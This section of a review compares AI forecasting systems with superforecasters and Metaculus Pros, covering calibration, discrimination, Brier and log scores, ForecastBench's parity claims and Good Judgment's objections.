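The human figure is less certain than the models' figure. The superforecasters answered about 28 market questions each, and many answered the same ones. Fitting three numbers to so few outcomes can inflate the result by more than the correction removes. When Vaticinus Research compared people and models on the same 56 questions, the gap was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

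The superforecasters may also have benefited from being compared with an old market price. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on those 56 questions, while Dominus gives 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round, probably because Vaticinus Research used the older price from the prompt. If so, a superforecaster would appear to add information just by copying the current price, which a model without web access could not look up. This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the superforecasters also beat the newer price in Dominus's analysis.

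The low average for models is better supported, since it is based on about 371,000 forecasts and stayed near zero when Vaticinus Research fitted the formula on half of one round's questions and tested it on the other half. But it mostly reflects ForecastBench's own standard runs, in which models were given at most a set of news articles. Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, added 0.004 on average, although almost all of that came from a single round.

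Models added almost nothing to the price by this measure, so showing it to them made little difference. Tiwari and colleagues found that their models did add something, but that showing them the existing forecast cut the possible improvement in Brier score from 0.0015 to 0.0007. They therefore recommend collecting the model's forecast independently and combining the two afterwards. *Forecasting Future Language* instead combined the price with forecasts from models that had already seen it, using markets about earnings calls. The combination consistently beat the market, so seeing the price doesn't always prevent a model from adding information.

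## How do models compare with superforecasters and professional forecasters?

The best AI systems now score about as well as groups of the best human forecasters, although they were clearly worse until mid-2025. Similar scores do not show that they are equally well calibrated. The clearest comparison of their calibration is from 2024, when bots were less well calibrated than people and worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

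Two groups of people serve as the benchmark for models. Superforecasters earned the name through exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The company Good Judgment owns the trademark and sells their forecasts. Metaculus picks its Pro forecasters for their records on its platform and how clearly they explain their reasoning.

### Bots and Pros in 2024

Ten Pros and 55 bots took part in the first Metaculus bot tournament, in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the Pros did not answer and picked the nine-bot team that did best on them. It then compared the team's median forecast with the Pros' median on 113 other yes-or-no questions.

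To plot the calibration curves, Metaculus sorted each side's forecasts from lowest to highest and divided them into five equal groups. The Pros' curve was fairly close to the diagonal. The typical forecast in their lowest group was 2%, and none of those events happened, while the typical forecast in their highest group was 83%, and 72% of those events happened. The bots' curve was noticeably below the diagonal, and events they put at 29% happened only 12% of the time.

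Each group contains about two dozen questions, so these frequencies have standard errors of eight to nine points. The bots' 17-point gap is a little under two standard errors, and the Pros' 11-point gap is about one and a half. The position of the bots' whole curve is therefore better evidence of miscalibration than any single point on it.

As an earlier example showed, these figures, 29% and 12%, can fit either a Yes bias or underconfidence. Metaculus interprets the bots' curve as a Yes bias. The five questions on which the bots did worst relative to the Pros fit this reading, because the bots gave probabilities of 70–75% and all five resolved No. But Metaculus chose these questions because the bots did badly on them, so they are not a fair sample.

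To measure discrimination, Metaculus subtracted each group's average forecast on questions that resolved No from its average on questions that resolved Yes. The difference was 36 percentage points for the Pros and 21 for the bots. A uniform Yes bias can't explain the bots' smaller difference, because adding ten points to every forecast raises both averages equally. Underconfidence could explain part of it, since moving every forecast halfway to 50% halves the difference without changing which events the forecaster ranks as more likely.

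The tournament also included sets of related questions, such as these three about the total value of all cryptocurrencies on September 29, 2024:

- Will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
- Will it be more than $2 trillion?
- Will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

The last two probabilities should add up to the first. On average, the Pros' added up to 1.02 times the first, and the bots' to 1.24 times. At that ratio, if the bots gave 50% to the first question, their answers to the other two would total 62%. A 12-point bias toward Yes on all three questions would produce exactly this error. Hedging could also produce it, because pulling forecasts toward 50% raises small probabilities the most, and the two narrower questions have smaller probabilities than the broad one.

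### How the gap closed

Metaculus has repeated the comparison five times. The scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for summer 2026, from Wilson. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent when Pros give the outcome 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
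| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 69.8% |

The scores are differences in log scores multiplied by 100, like the peer scores described earlier, so one point means the bots gave what happened about 1% more or less probability, in relative terms, than the Pros did. The last column applies the average score to a single case, in which the Pros gave the correct outcome 70%. A score of −20.03 is then equivalent to the bots giving it 57.3%.

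The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer score is not the strongest evidence of a tie, even though it is the closest to zero. The summer data are consistent with either side being ahead by about six points.

The tournaments also differed. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus used a single bot as its bot "team". All the questions were yes-or-no until the first quarter of 2025, when Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, according to Wilson and Bash. But the improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. It also appears on yes-or-no questions alone, where the bots' score rose from −14.8 to −2.51.

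Better models probably explain much of the improvement. In the spring survey of bot makers, all the top ten respondents outside Metaculus used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. The software around the models also seems to matter more than it did. A standard Metaculus bot running o3 came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best standard bot in spring 2026 came 18th of 173.

In spring 2026, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. A forecaster can win most questions and still make worse forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 90%. The bolder forecaster gains 5 points when the event happens, which is 90% of the time, but loses 69 points when it doesn't, for an average loss of 2 points per question. The Pros may therefore have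 been somewhat overconfident in spring, or the bots may have been lucky on a few questions.

### Four Pros ahead of every bot

The teams tied in summer 2026, but the top four individual forecasters were all Pros, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The teams could still tie because a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, which can be much better than the individual forecasts. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot.

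The bots' median forecast can be at least as accurate as the Pros' even when every individual bot is less accurate than the Pros. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. Three Pros all forecast 66%, while three bots forecast 55%, 70% and 82%. The bots' median is exactly right and the Pros' is off by four points. If a different bot is closest on each question, every bot will have larger errors than the Pros over a whole tournament.

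The rules probably make Pros' forecasts more alike than bots' forecasts. In spring 2026, Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. Each Pro's forecast may therefore already reflect what the others know, so taking the median may add less information. Bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Combining the bots' forecasts improved their scores. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in summer the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

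The individual rankings are also less decisive than they seem. They use total points, so a bot that leaves questions unanswered falls behind. In spring, the highest-ranked bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49 points on the 94 questions it answered, almost the same as the ninth-ranked Pro's 20.57 on 98. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.16, a higher average than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Most of these averages are uncertain by six points or more in either direction.

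Still, with 274 bots in the summer tournament, a few should have scored well by luck alone. There were only ten Pros, yet four of them finished above every bot, which suggests that the best individual Pros were somewhat better than the best individual bots.

### A median compared with a mean

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports a much larger human advantage. Lu gave 12 models news summaries and tested them on 464 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Ten experts hired by Metaculus had answered some of the same questions. The paper gives a Brier score of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.1352 for o3, the best model.

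However, 0.0225 is the experts' median squared error, while o3's figure is evidently an average, which can be very different. If a forecaster correctly gives 90% to each of a long series of events, the squared error is 0.01 on nine questions out of ten and 0.81 on the tenth. The median is 0.01, but the average, which is the Brier score, is 0.09. Lu also reports the experts' averages, which allow a fairer comparison.

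| Questions from | Experts, average Brier score | o3, average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 0.157 (157 questions) | 0.135 (334 questions) |
| October–December 2024 | 0.122 (41 questions) | 0.138 (130 questions) |

The experts did slightly worse than o3 in the first period and slightly better in the second. Neither difference is much more than one standard error, and the experts answered only some of the questions, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. The study therefore doesn't show whether the experts or o3 were better.

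A tie between o3 and the experts would be surprising, because the Pros beat the bot team by their largest margin in the second quarter of 2025, when bot makers could use o3. Lu's test was a backtest, so leaked news could have helped o3. But for the later period, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, and o3 scored about the same (0.138 against 0.135).

Lu plots calibration curves for the models but not for the experts. Most models were overconfident, especially when they gave high probabilities. GPT-4.1 was fairly well calibrated up to about 70%, but events to which it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it forecast. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities of almost 100% to a set of events, only half of which happened. Below 10%, the models were fairly well calibrated. A mixture of overconfidence and Yes bias would produce this concentration of errors at high probabilities.

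The prompt changed this pattern. When Lu asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened, two versions of Claude Sonnet became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Whether human forecasters look better or worse calibrated than a model can therefore depend on the prompt.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first, fourth and fifth. AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP's *Start-ups are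 betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) notes that no AI had won before.

These were specialized systems, but Metaculus also enters its own standard bots. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the best of these ranked 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that fall and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Those ranks are high partly because many people answered only a few questions. Among forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the same bots ranked 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54.

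With only fifty questions, luck could have had a large effect on the results. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches, but they helped persuade him that AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that AI systems could not compete. He says the systems are still sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

### ForecastBench reaches parity

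ForecastBench has compared models with superforecasters since its first round in July 2024, in which the public also took part. Lu gives the public's score as 0.121. The public's median forecast initially ranked second, behind the superforecasters', but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as new models overtook it.

Superforecasters stayed ahead for longer. The first two rows below show Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better), and the last two show the Brier Index (higher is better).

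| Date | Questions | Superforecasters | Best AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| January 2026 | All | 0.085 | 0.102 (Grok 4.20 preview, tied with Cassi) |
| April 2026 | Market | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| August 2026 | Market | 75.6% | 76.6% (Cassi) |

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) extended the trend and predicted that models would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November. All three happened a little early. Models matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by Dominus's count, Cassi's system first passed them on market questions on June 29.

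On July 16, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had likely reached overall parity with superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* had claimed parity in November 2025, but from a backtest. The institute's one-sided tests of whether each system was worse than the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry.

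A high p-value shows only that the data are consistent with equal accuracy. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind correspond to scores about one standard error below the superforecasters', so those systems may well have been slightly worse. Cassi was about a quarter of a standard error behind.

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is no more certain. Dominus calculates that Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters' score was 0.0173 better, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The 0.0047 difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

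### Good Judgment's objections

A week later, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the announcement compares new AI systems with human performance from two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how people and AI compare, but the institute lists some of the same problems in its own caveats.

**The human forecasts are old.** Thirty-nine superforecasters answered questions once, on July 21, 2024, and the newest models have not answered any of those questions. The comparison therefore relies on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual mix of easy and hard market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their advantage over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

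That check does not cover changes in the accuracy of market prices. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's error. If prices are more accurate now than in 2024, beating them by the same margin takes more skill, so the comparison understates the skill of the newer AI systems. It overstates their skill if prices are less accurate.

**The superforecasters in ForecastBench worked alone.** According to Good Judgment, about eight people answered each question, and they had many questions, little time and few chances to update their forecasts. Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 people to each question, and they discuss it and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals, so ForecastBench probably understates what superforecasters can do.

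A reader of the institute's October 2025 update made the opposite complaint, that Bastani and colleagues had compared a single model with the median of a group, which usually beats the group's members. If individual superforecasters typically differ from their group's average by ten percentage points, their Brier scores are about 0.01 worse than the average's. That is more than half of superforecasters' 0.017 lead in January. A system that ties with the median is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone, even if it is worse than a team working together.

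The leading AI entries are no longer single forecasts either. xAI averaged eight forecasts from one model, and Cassi combines forecasts from several models.

**The questions are too easy or too short-term.** Good Judgment's clients ask about new situations with little data, while ForecastBench's dataset questions come from public statistics that developers can study in advance. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some of these are also statistical, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Most of the resolved questions also have short horizons, so parity on ForecastBench is little evidence of parity on forecasts several years ahead.

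**Systems may copy market prices.** Good Judgment says no one has explored whether the top systems make their own forecasts or repackage the market's. Cassi's description of its system partly answers this. On questions from prediction platforms, the system compares its forecast with the market price and lets a language model revise the forecast if the two are far apart. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

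However, copying the market price can't fully explain Cassi's result. Dominus calculated that even copying the more recent price from the day forecasts were due would have earned an index of 72.3%, compared with Cassi's 76.6%. The superforecasters also saw a market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters consistently beat the market. In September 2025, for example, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s (percent), and the Fed cut rates.

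This is weak evidence about calibration. The Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves its log score by 8 points if the event happens, but the penalty is infinite if it doesn't. One correct forecast can't show whether 100% was justified.

Other parts of the case against parity are outdated. In April 2026, Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in March, but three had since dropped below them. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. *Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus as reporting that Pros beat bots "by a large margin", but the reports on spring and summer 2026, published since then, found no significant difference between the two groups.

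The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 to replace the 2024 forecasts, but it does not seem to have published results yet. On November 19, after speaking with people at the institute, Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity. Good Judgment has proposed a competition with continuous updating, questions chosen by decision-makers and public forecasts from both sides.

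### What equal scores imply for calibration

Two forecasters can get the same score even if one is much worse calibrated. The table shows an invented example. As in the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the questions resolve Yes, so outcome uncertainty is 0.221.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.002 | 0.083 | 0.140 |
| Bots | 0.012 | 0.093 | 0.140 |

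The bots' probabilities are typically off by 11 percentage points and the people's by 4 or 5, but the bots offset this with better discrimination, meaning they better separate events that happen from those that don't. Perfect recalibration would improve the bots' score to 0.128 and the people's only to 0.138. If today's bots still have a larger calibration error than the Pros, a tie in Brier score means the bots discriminate better.

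Metaculus uses log scores, for which the average cost of stating *p* when events happen at a rate *q* is

100 × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))] points.

Stating 29% for events that happen 12% of the time lowers the score by 8.3 points per question. The observed 12% may have been unusually low by chance, though, and Metaculus suggested a smaller correction at the time, from 30% to 20%. If that correction is right, the error lowers the score by 2.6 points. On questions like these, miscalibration could therefore account for between a quarter and three quarters of a gap as large as the bots' 11.3-point gap in 2024.

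By the same calculation, the recent ties are weak evidence about the bots' calibration. The interval for spring 2026 extends to −4.9 points, so the bots could still have a bias that lowers their score by 2.6 points, even if they discriminate as well as the Pros. Better discrimination could also offset calibration errors, so a score near zero rules out very large errors only if the bots don't discriminate better than the Pros.

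Newer calibration curves for both groups on the same questions are hard to find. Metaculus' spring report gives none. Bastani and colleagues write that Cassi does not recalibrate its forecasts because current models are already broadly well calibrated, but they give no calibration figures. The extremizing results in *AIA Forecaster* suggest that both groups were underconfident after averaging, but those results come from o3 and questions from 2024.

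ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so researchers could already plot calibration curves for people and models, but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. With 57 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated group would have an expected calibration error of about 0.14 by chance. The 521 resolved dataset questions would give a more precise curve, but many concern the same data series at different dates, and they test a kind of forecasting that superforecasters rarely do.
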